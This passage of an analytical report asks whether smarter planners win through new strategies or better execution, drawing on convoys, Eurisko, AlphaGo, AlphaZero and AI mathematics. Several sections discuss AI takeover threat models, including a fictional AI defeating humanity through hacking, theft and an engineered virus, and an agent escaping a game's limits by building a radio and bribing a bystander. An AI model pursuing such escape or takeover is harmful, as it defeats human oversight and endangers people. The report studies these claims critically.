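# Whether Greater Intelligence Produces New Strategies or Better Use of Known Ones in War, Economics and Statecraft

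## What counts as a new strategy and what counts as better execution

People who study war, business and diplomacy have long asked how much greater intelligence helps in a contest. The prospect of AI systems that outperform humans at most intellectual work raises the narrower question of whether a far more capable planner would win by methods nobody had thought of or by using familiar methods faster, more accurately and in greater number.

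A modern army facing a more intelligent planner might lose to a strategy its staff had never heard of, or to an opponent who moves, supplies, shells and deceives much as it does, but with fewer mistakes and no pauses. A trading firm could face a rival that offers a new kind of contract, or one that prices existing contracts better. A foreign ministry could face a bargaining move it has never seen, or a counterpart who has read every cable and never misjudges a concession.

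Military writers disagree about whether to expect new strategies or better execution. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, points to AlphaDogfight, a simulated air-combat competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot 15–0, partly by firing its gun as the two aircraft flew head-on at each other. Pilot training bans that shot because of the risk of collision. The program learned the tactic in its own training rather than being programmed with it. Scharre takes this as evidence that machines will fight differently as well as better.

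The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, separates smarter decisions from faster ones and expects less from both than enthusiasts do. He writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". He treats Germany's defeat of France in 1940, the standard example of one side outwitting another, as a gamble, because the French and British commanders could have cut off the German columns in the Ardennes had they read the attack sooner. A superior planner might have picked the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble.

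Business researchers have a similar dispute. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reviews the arguments of sceptics, including Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger, who hold that innovative strategy comes from new theories about how the world works. On this view, a system trained to predict existing text would stay within ideas that people have already put into words. If the sceptics are right, AI will only ever improve the execution of known strategies. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists what would let AI exceed humans at devising strategy and negotiation tactics among its unresolved technical questions.

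### The terms

A strategy is a plan that connects the means an actor has to the ends it wants, against others who also plan. Operations are the campaigns that carry out a strategy, each arranging many actions across time and distance. Tactics, such as the head-on gunshot, are the ways units fight a single engagement or negotiators handle a single meeting. In 1940 the German strategy was to knock France out of the war quickly, the thrust through the Ardennes was the operation, and the tactics included using dive bombers to cover the crossing of the Meuse. An actor can do something new at any of these levels, and a new tactic may serve a very old strategy.

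A new strategy is one that informed experts had not identified as an option before somebody used it. Better execution means choosing among known options more accurately, or carrying them out faster, more thoroughly or in greater number. Choosing counts as execution because it adds no new option. For example, a general who picks the right plan from those taught at every staff college has executed better but has not produced a new strategy.

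### Three ways of being more intelligent

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises three forms he says a greater-than-human intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

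Working faster has a different effect from adding people. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one would. Groups also have to spend effort communicating.

Of the three forms, only quality clearly promises new methods. A fast mind or a large team does things that people could do with more time or more hands, so its gains look at first like better execution, but they can include methods that nobody knows today and that people would need a century to work out. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold, so that a century of military science arrives in a decade. Human-style thinking would have produced every step, yet an opposing navy would still face things its experts had never considered. Bostrom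 accepts that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but gives them the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others.

A cruder way to produce something new is to make many attempts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that many discoveries come from combining known concepts, and that an AI system can test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers (the problem on which some widely used encryption rests) in minutes for a few hundred dollars. When trials are this cheap, very poor odds are acceptable. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance, and five thousand give over 99%. This method requires a quick and reliable way to recognise a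 success, which exists for factoring but not for war plans.

A gradual increase in computing power can also suddenly make new plans usable. Pruet and colleagues describe operations that contain a trap, which is a move that looks attractive until the planner follows its consequences past a certain number of steps. A side that can plan beyond that depth can set traps that its opponent cannot avoid.

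### New by how much

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). These categories offer a way to grade how new a strategy is.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The tank combined armour and guns with the tracks of a farm tractor, and the mortgage-backed security combined the home loan with the tradable bond.

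In exploratory creativity, people follow an accepted set of rules but find options within them that others had overlooked or dismissed. French planners knew of the Ardennes route that Germany used in 1940, but had judged it poor for a large armoured force. Low-cost airlines sold ordinary flights without meals or seat assignments, and flew far fewer types of aircraft.

Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Boden's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes a change in a style of thinking so decisive that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. Nuclear deterrence fits this description because it gave a state reason to build its most powerful force in the hope of never using it. Paper money that no bank will exchange for gold also fits, because it dropped the rule that money must be a valuable commodity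 or represent one.

The definition of a new method applies differently to each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Experts could not have listed a transformational option, since their own rules excluded it. They often could have listed an exploratory one, so the historian has to check whether they did. With combinations, they usually knew the parts but had missed the pairing. Boden also holds that AI can model all three kinds, sometimes with impressive results, which puts her at odds with the business sceptics. However, modelling a transformation in art is very different from finding one that wins a war. How much a stronger searcher could find depends on whether the field is a rich domain, meaning one whose options are too numerous and irregular for people to search fully or set firm limits on.

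The grade can also change as people learn what to do with an invention. Pruet and colleagues recall that factories first used electricity as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power. That was better execution of an old layout. Owners later gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which was a different way to run a factory. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI use may lag behind its potential in the same way.

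### Three tests

Claims of novelty are easy to make after a victory, so the cases in the rest of this report face the same three tests:

- Would informed experts have listed the option beforehand?
- Could the old method have had the same effect if run more slowly?
- Did opponents have to change their own methods in reply?

A method is new if it was not among the options people already knew about. Manuals, war games, training rules and rejected proposals are the best evidence of those options, because they date from before the event. If the old method could have produced the same result more slowly, the change is a gain in pace rather than a different way of producing the result. Pace may still decide the contest, since a slow success can come after the war is over. However original a change was, its importance can be judged by how much it forced the opponent to act differently.

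The head-on shot in Scharre's dogfight was not new by the definition used here, because instructors already knew of it and had banned it. But it was more than an old method done faster, since a pilot who tries it with human speed and precision risks a collision. Scharre writes that superhuman precision "opens up novel strategies unavailable to humans", which is accurate if "novel" means newly usable. Some of the disagreement over whether machines fight differently comes from failing to separate tactics people don't know about from tactics they know but can't use. One competition cannot show how air forces would adapt.

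The convoy system of 1917 is a simpler and better documented case. In April, German submarines sank about 860,000 tons of Allied merchant shipping, more than Britain could sustain, and British grain reserves fell to six weeks' supply. Most merchant ships sailed alone while warships patrolled the sea lanes. Late that month the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, agreed to group ocean-going merchant ships under naval escort. Of 16,539 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy between May 1917 and the armistice, 154 sank, under 1%, and 52 of those were stragglers or victims of natural hazards. Of the 1,757 larger ships lost in British home waters during the unrestricted submarine campaign, 1,500 were sailing independently.

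Experts already knew about convoys. Navies had escorted merchant ships since the Middle Ages, Sweden had revived the practice in 1915, and British warships had escorted the Dutch trade from July 1916. The War Cabinet proposed convoys in March 1917, but the Admiralty refused, partly because its staff overestimated how many escorts they would need. The staff took the number of ships needing escort from customs figures that counted every arrival and departure, which gave 2,400 a week, when only about 140 a week were on ocean voyages. They also assumed that each merchant ship needed its own escort. *British Admiralty Memorandum Concerning Convoys from New York and Ports Northward* (reproduced by the Naval History and Heritage Command), which went to Washington with a cable of 1 May 1917, called for 14 escort vessels and 18 destroyers to run a convoy every four days in each direction.

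More time would not have made patrols and lone sailings work. They had been tried for the whole war, and each extra month meant more ships lost. Convoys worked differently, by reducing the number of separate targets a submarine could find and forcing it to attack where escorts were waiting, usually with a single chance before the counterattack. The Germans had to respond by turning from inbound ships to outbound ones, then putting more effort into the Mediterranean, and later into British coastal waters where ships left their convoys. Their response was limited because they changed their targets and locations more than their weapons.

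The convoy system counts as better execution because it was a known option, chosen once its demands had been estimated correctly. It broke a campaign that might have starved Britain. Two officials, R. G. H. Henderson and Norman Leslie, corrected the shipping figures, which took access to the right records more than genius. The finished system also used aircraft and the navy's code-breakers, which no age-of-sail convoy had. That makes it partly combinational in Boden's sense, and is a fair reason to treat newness as a matter of degree.

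### Why the answer matters

Defenders can prepare for known methods. If superior intelligence mostly means better execution, they need to make existing defences larger, faster and less prone to error, which is hard. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the best 1% of humans. Finding and exploiting software flaws is a known method, but defences sized for today's attackers could fail against that many. Weisiger is reassured by air gapping, the practice of keeping critical computers off any outside network, and says that AI would have no reliable way around it. Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant on removable drives, suggests he relies on air gapping too heavily.

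A defender facing methods not on the list has to rely on surviving the surprise and adapting. The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach, with a more resilient AI industry and the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they change.

The value of a lead in AI depends on the same point. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that advanced AI will produce new weapons and give this advantage to whoever builds it first. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive. Weisiger expects the first mover to gain much less, because opponents could still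 retaliate with nuclear weapons and would learn to counter whatever hurts them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that a decisive advantage is achievable, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

This raises the question of whether a state that is falling behind has reason to strike first. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker state loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse than war. New methods make the abrupt case more plausible, although the arrival of Mitre's million programmers would also be abrupt.

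Patell and Guest name three things a weaker state cannot be sure of: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the rival is about to get it, and that the rival would use it to destroy the weaker state. If, for example, the state puts the chance of each at one half, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three is one in eight. Even if an attack were certain to work, it would then make sense only if defeat would be more than eight times as bad as the war. If the state puts each chance at 90%, the chance of all three is about 73%, and a defeat only 1.4 times as bad as the war is enough. These beliefs can be mistaken. Frelinger and Mueller warn that the expectation alone of an overwhelming first-mover advantage drives a dangerous race, and Weisiger thinks military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about it.

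## Why a stronger searcher might find strategies others cannot conceive

The case for new methods starts with the idea that strategy is a search through possible plans. If a commander has 20 options at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰ plans, or about ten trillion, not counting the opponent's replies. A hundred staff officers who each examined one plan a minute, day and night for a year, would cover about 53 million, or one in 195,000. Real campaigns involve far more than ten decisions.

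Planners skip almost all possible plans and look where experience suggests the good ones are. This makes planning possible, but it biases the small set they examine. They favour plans that resemble past successes, suit the units they already have and are easy to explain to a superior. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, argues that armed forces see the world through categories drawn from past experience and are slow to change them. He notes that the US Army still advocated horse cavalry, even against tanks, a month before Germany invaded Poland.

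A stronger searcher would reach plans outside this part. Some of the gain would come from examining more plans, but most of it has to come from looking in different places, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with their length. A machine a million times faster than the hundred officers would finish the ten-step plans in about ten weeks, yet in a year it would cover only one in 600,000 of the fifteen-step plans.

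A searcher that understands very little can still find something new if it looks where others don't. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, of the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The algorithm varied designs at random and kept the best ones. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio and picked up its signal from a nearby computer. Although the algorithm had no knowledge of electronics, it could reach this design because no habits excluded it.

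The argument then depends on how rich the domain is. A domain's richness depends on how many options it has, how irregular they are, and what mind is searching them. Noughts and crosses is not rich for an adult, who can learn every line of play. Chess is much richer, and chess between two people at a real table is richer still, because a player can also distract the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece when nobody is looking. War, trade and diplomacy are all rich domains.

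In a rich domain, nobody can show that the plans nobody has examined yet include nothing useful. Physical laws set some firm limits. For example, no amount of cleverness will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But few of the things that decide a war or a negotiation have such clear limits.

### Cognitive uncontainability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if others can't foresee the options it will use. The usual reason is that the agent is smarter than they are. However, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that the agent may instead be less competent overall but searching a part of the space of options that people find difficult. Bird and Layzell's algorithm is an example. A surprising move is therefore weak evidence of superior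 intelligence.

A narrow domain can limit even a very intelligent agent. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital adds that this holds only while the agent stays inside the game. If it could turn its own transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have the far wider options of the real world.

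Strong cognitive uncontainability is a stricter condition, in which the agent's plan depends on facts that others don't know, so they would not recognise the plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the tenth century who wants to cool a house. That person could think of moving somewhere colder or running stream water through the living room, but not of air conditioning. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything until they learned how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

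A military equivalent would be an intelligence officer in 1930 given photographs of the uranium plants that the United States built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. The officer would have seen enormous buildings that used a great deal of electricity and produced almost nothing. Nobody in 1930 could have explained why the plants were dangerous, because physicists did not discover nuclear fission until December 1938.

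Spying can defend against ordinary surprises. The French could have prepared for the German attack through the Ardennes if they had captured the plan and believed it. But capturing a strongly uncontainable plan would not help unless the defender also learned the facts it relies on.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A novice facing a chess engine will therefore be unable to predict many of its moves. But the novice can be almost certain of losing, knowing only that the engine is designed to win and has beaten much stronger players from the same starting position.

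Judging how far this carries over to war or diplomacy would require similar evidence from those fields. Chess engines have played huge numbers of games from level positions, but no AI system has a comparable record of running wars. The two sides in a war also rarely start level. This matters because a chess engine with only its king left cannot beat a novice who has a king and queen and knows the basic checkmate.

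A move can also be unpredictable without being a new method. The novice may know every type of move the engine makes, such as forks, pins and exchanges, and still lose because he can't predict which one it will play or understand why. Game-playing programs have found moves that experts had dismissed, but the novice's defeat isn't evidence of that.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI, and that this result is much easier to predict than the moves that would lead to it. They compare people today to the Aztecs who first saw Spanish ships and had no way to anticipate guns. The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable defeats humanity. They offer it as an illustration rather than a forecast, since they expect a real superintelligence to have better options than human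 authors can think of.

Readers can follow Sable's methods, which include hacking, stealing money and releasing an engineered virus, so the story supports the danger of superior execution more directly than the existence of unknown strategies. The Aztec comparison is also weaker than it looks. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital after a smallpox epidemic and with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and exploiting a rival's resentful neighbours was a very old method. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they need only one decisive option to exist, whether or not it is new. That is true, but their conclusion about who would win is then separate from the claim that the winner would use strategies nobody could conceive.

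Zweibelson applies the stronger claim to war. He observes that people conceived every existing theory of war, so an advanced AI might develop different ones. People might be unable to understand these new theories because they require either more intelligence than humans have or a nonhuman way of thinking. His main concern is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level of human organisation. Zweibelson thinks a superintelligent singleton might change or abolish war in ways people would not recognise.

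He sets a high bar for this kind of change. He thinks drones, hypersonic missiles and even tungsten rods dropped from orbit would not meet it, because they would force opponents to recalculate but leave the basic idea of war intact. He acknowledges that his argument is speculative, that military realists will probably find it absurd, and that the routes to a singleton are "decades if not centuries away". He made that estimate in 2023, when he could still describe AI as exceptional only at narrow tasks.

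Zweibelson gives no example of an incomprehensible theory of war, and it would be unfair to ask him for one. But no observation seems to count against the claim. If AI systems keep producing plans that officers understand, a believer can always say they are not yet intelligent enough.

### The universality objection

Some thinkers use the theory of computation to argue that no strategy could be permanently beyond human understanding. A simple calculating device can carry out only certain procedures, but above a modest threshold a device becomes universal, meaning it can carry out any step-by-step procedure given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper passes this threshold, since Alan Turing modelled his universal machine on a human clerk following rules. If an AI's thinking is also a computation, a sufficiently patient person could work through all of it, and minds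 would differ only in speed and memory.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Computers and writing can make up for their limited speed and memory. On this view, no strategy could be beyond us in the way that air conditioning is beyond a chimpanzee. The tenth-century observer lacked knowledge but could have acquired it.

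In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman compare human groups to cellular automata, grids of very simple cells that each react only to their neighbours. No single cell can do much, but with enough cells the grid can simulate any machine. Once a system is universal in this sense, what it can do depends on its total resources and no longer on the complexity of its parts. They think that humans went through such a transition, and that language, printing and the internet then let many ordinary brains achieve what no individual could. They suggest that Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and had more knowledge to build on.

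Barak and Edelman therefore see no strong reason to expect a second transition putting AI as far above humans as humans are above other animals. They think Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" is poorly defined and presume it would emerge from enough speed and parallelism. If they are right, only Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence remain, and humans using AI tools would share in both.

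The reply is that two systems able to compute the same things can still differ in how long they take. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay mainly about the limits of computation, the pseudonymous writer Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has existed. Gwern also doubts that the ant itself would understand anything, since most of the understanding would be in the notebooks.

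A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations in a second. A person doing one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to do the same work, and even then might follow every step without understanding the purpose of any of them. Gwern quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's suggestion that "maybe computers have thoughts that people cannot think", and adds that some problems would take more training or memory than any human has.

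Deutsch can answer part of this reply. People can usually understand an idea without repeating the work that produced it. A student can learn calculus in a year, though mathematicians took many centuries to invent it. Likewise, a long computation may produce a plan with a short explanation, which other AI systems could help people find. Whether every good plan has such an explanation is an open question, since some might work only because of thousands of small details.

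In a contest, though, a defender has to understand the plan before it succeeds. Deutsch's universality argument allows for an explanation that arrives ten years after a defeat, which is too late to help the defeated side. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a strategy would stay incomprehensible forever, but the strategy could still surprise the defender. It could also be new, since experts can often understand afterwards a method they had failed to think of beforehand.

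### From possibility to payoff

An unsearched space may contain a winning plan, but it may not contain many, or any much better than the plans people already have. How much a searcher can gain depends on how widely plans vary in quality. As a simplification, suppose a searcher examines plans at random and their quality follows a bell curve. The best of a thousand plans will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Examining a thousand times as many plans therefore increases the best plan's lead over an average one by only about half.

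The result changes if a few plans are vastly better than the rest. Under one common model (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), the quality of the best plan found grows with the square root of the number examined, so the same thousandfold increase in searching makes the best plan about 32 times better. Real planners don't search at random, but people who expect AI to find decisive new strategies are assuming something like this second case. Nuclear weapons suggest that it sometimes holds. We have less reason to expect it in a problem like scheduling convoys, where every workable plan uses the same ships and ocean.

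History gives some reason to expect surprises. Anyone in the tenth century who thought they knew every way to cool a house was wrong, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have a complete list of options. But the advances of the past thousand years came from millions of people building things, measuring them and writing down what happened, as well as from thinking.

A strategy that depends on unknown physical facts requires experiments. Many different laws of nature may fit everything an agent knows, and intelligence alone cannot reveal which is true. Singling out one of a million equally plausible hypotheses takes about 20 yes-or-no experiments, even if they are perfectly designed, because each can at best halve the number remaining. A more intelligent agent would choose better experiments and learn more from old data, but it would still have to wait for the new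 results.

The inventions that seem to favour pure thought mostly support this point. Zweibelson recalls that in 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* predicted that powered flight would take up to ten million years. The Wrights succeeded through experiment, not reasoning alone. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes because they distrusted the published figures for lift. Bird and Layzell's radio also came from testing. Their algorithm tried its designs on real transistors, and it could not have found the radio in a simulator that left out radio waves.

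The atomic bomb shows how far theory can reduce the need for a trial. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete one, because physicists were confident in the design after years of laboratory measurements. The uranium came from the vast plants at Oak Ridge. The plutonium bomb had a more difficult design, and the United States tested it in New Mexico first.

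Experiments take time and equipment, and rivals may notice them, so unknown physics is an unlikely source of sudden surprise, at least for an AI without its own laboratories. Surprises seem more likely where the relevant facts are already published but nobody has connected them, or where tests are easy to run in private. For example, an attacker can try thousands of intrusions on its own copy of a program before touching the real target, whereas nobody can rehearse the collapse of an alliance that way.

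### New ideas in AI mathematics

Mathematics suits a searcher that works mainly by thinking, since most proofs need no laboratory and a computer can check some of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reports on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two within a budget of $300 per problem, and five in total with extra attempts and larger budgets. All five solutions were verified in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Thomas Bloom, who selected the problems, describes the methods behind two of the solutions as elementary and calls a third, which proves a conjecture from 1962, surprisingly short and elegant. He considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest, and says mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research. Assessments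 of other AI proofs from 2026 are similarly mixed. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that a proof extending his own work uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know between them, plus a leap of intuition that he cannot yet explain. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. These proofs mostly combine known tools in ways that people had missed, but the combinations still count as new methods because specialists had worked on some of the problems for decades without finding them.

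It is too early to judge the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, which cover 372 groups of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, but four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Lean also cannot establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of its 68 Erdős problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. Working out which ideas are new will take longer,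 partly because some of the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

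## What game-playing programs found that experts had missed

Games make it easier to judge whether a machine has found a new idea than mathematical proofs do, since specialists can take months to decide whether an AI-written proof contains one. Textbooks and databases show what experts knew beforehand, and each game ends with a clear result. Games are also the only contests in which machines have plainly surpassed the best human strategists and left a record of every decision.

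### Eurisko's fleets

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which players spend a trillion credits on a space fleet and then fight each other. His program Eurisko had worked through the game's several hundred rules and constraints (the figure is from the abstract of his paper on the project, as copied by a player into the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*). Eurisko simulated battles between possible fleets, kept the features of the winning fleets, and revised its own rules of thumb about what to try next.

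Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, recalls that many people had expected sleek "Star Destroyers" to do well, but the winners were "Rocks", ships built inside asteroids and armed with nuclear missiles. The rules made these hulls cheap and well armoured but slow. collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, lists 96 ships in Lenat's fleet, 75 of them identical missile-carrying rocks. The tournament didn't test whether a fleet could reach the battle or fight another one afterwards, as a real navy must, so Eurisko could give up speed with almost no disadvantage.

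In a passage reproduced in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, the engineer Eric Drexler writes that the other players laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a completely different fleet. Players on a Traveller forum, including Spinward Flow, have discussed how the slow armoured ships gave way to fast ones without armour. Lenat said that one of his tricks in the second year was sinking his own damaged ships so that they would not slow the rest. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

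Eurisko's first fleet was a new method, since experienced players had not considered it a serious option. It was also combinational in Boden's sense, because every part was in the rulebook. But even those players had little experience, because the tournaments were in their first year. Housman writes that rocks won several tournaments, so others may have copied the design or thought of it themselves. Lenat went through Eurisko's results each morning and threw out the bad ideas. He later gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

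### Move 37 and its effect on Go

Go is a harder test, because people have studied it for more than two thousand years. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one to press it down towards the edge. Professionals knew the shoulder hit well, but avoided it on the fifth line from the edge so early because they thought it let the opponent take too much territory underneath.

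AlphaGo had learned from a database of 30 million human moves, and Scharre reports that it put the chance of a human playing move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol at one in 10,000. It played the move anyway because its search of later positions rated the move highly. In Boden's categories, this was exploratory creativity. The odds are weaker evidence of inhuman thinking than they appear, because AlphaGo gave about the same odds to Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

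Part of AlphaGo's strength was greater accuracy. Scharre notes that it played conservatively once it was ahead, because its designers had it maximise the chance of winning rather than the margin. Professionals also play safe when they are winning, but they can't calculate the odds as precisely. Professionals mainly copied AlphaGo's play in the opening. For example, they began to invade corners early at the 3-3 point, a move teachers had long said gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board.

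Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the wider effect in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own preferred move. They scored the human move's quality as 100% minus the difference. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. The earlier that move came, the more novel they considered the game.

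The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Novelty also rose. Before the programs, moves that departed from all recorded sequences were about 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse, so novel moves were on average nearly as good as other moves, but not better.

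Memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the moves that didn't match also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. That figure also means that novelty is a low standard in this study, since nearly every game meets it. And because the study used KataGo to rate moves, players who adopted its preferences would score better even where those preferences were wrong.

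### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess engines, it won 155 games and lost six. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so AlphaZero won by judging positions better. Speed still mattered, however, and Stockfish has won most of the leading engine tournaments since its developers added a neural network to its fast search.

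AlphaZero often gave up pieces for lasting pressure on the opponent's king and pushed the pawns at the edge of the board far forward. Neither idea was entirely new; the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for similar pawn advances in the 1960s. AlphaZero used these ideas more often and judged better when they would work. Scharre says AlphaZero led grandmasters to explore new openings.

AlphaZero also confirmed much of what people already believed about chess, so centuries of human play had evidently found many of the good options. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the activity of its neural network at different stages of training and could read many familiar concepts from it, including threats, king safety and the mobility of pieces. The values the network placed on the pieces settled close to the ones that beginners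 learn. Grandmasters consider two replies to the first moves of an opening called the Ruy Lopez about equally good, and AlphaZero strongly favored one of them in two of four training runs and the other in the remaining two.

If AlphaZero's play relies on concepts that people lack, it should be possible to teach people those concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had also searched, and looked for patterns in the network's activity that separated the two, treating each pattern as a candidate concept.

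Researchers studying AlphaZero kept a concept only if examples of it improved the play of an earlier, weaker version of the program. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Together they solved 13 of 52 positions (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse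 on two.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero, playing White, first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Grandmasters had known for generations how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but AlphaZero combined the two in a new way.

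The experiment had no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They also counted only AlphaZero's choice as correct. The results suggest that people can learn some of a superhuman player's ideas. But the results are poor evidence that people could learn all of them, because the researchers had already removed concepts they couldn't teach to another program.

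Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, looked for a broader difference in style. They treated each position as a network that links pieces to the pieces they attack or defend and to the empty squares they control. They measured tension by the network's largest eigenvalue, which rises as the links become denser. In 1,200 grandmaster games and 1,200 games between top engines, tension in the human games reached a higher peak but fell sooner. Engines kept more pieces on the board and left conflicts unresolved for longer.

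This may reflect greater skill rather than a different kind of chess, because tension also rose steadily with skill among human players and was higher when they had more time to think. It tended to rise in Stockfish too as it searched further ahead. The simplest explanation is that players simplify positions when they can no longer calculate them, and engines reach that point later. Some differences in style remained at equal strength, and Cerioli and colleagues accept that their measure can't clearly separate stronger play from distinctively artificial play.

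### Poker bets and head-on shots

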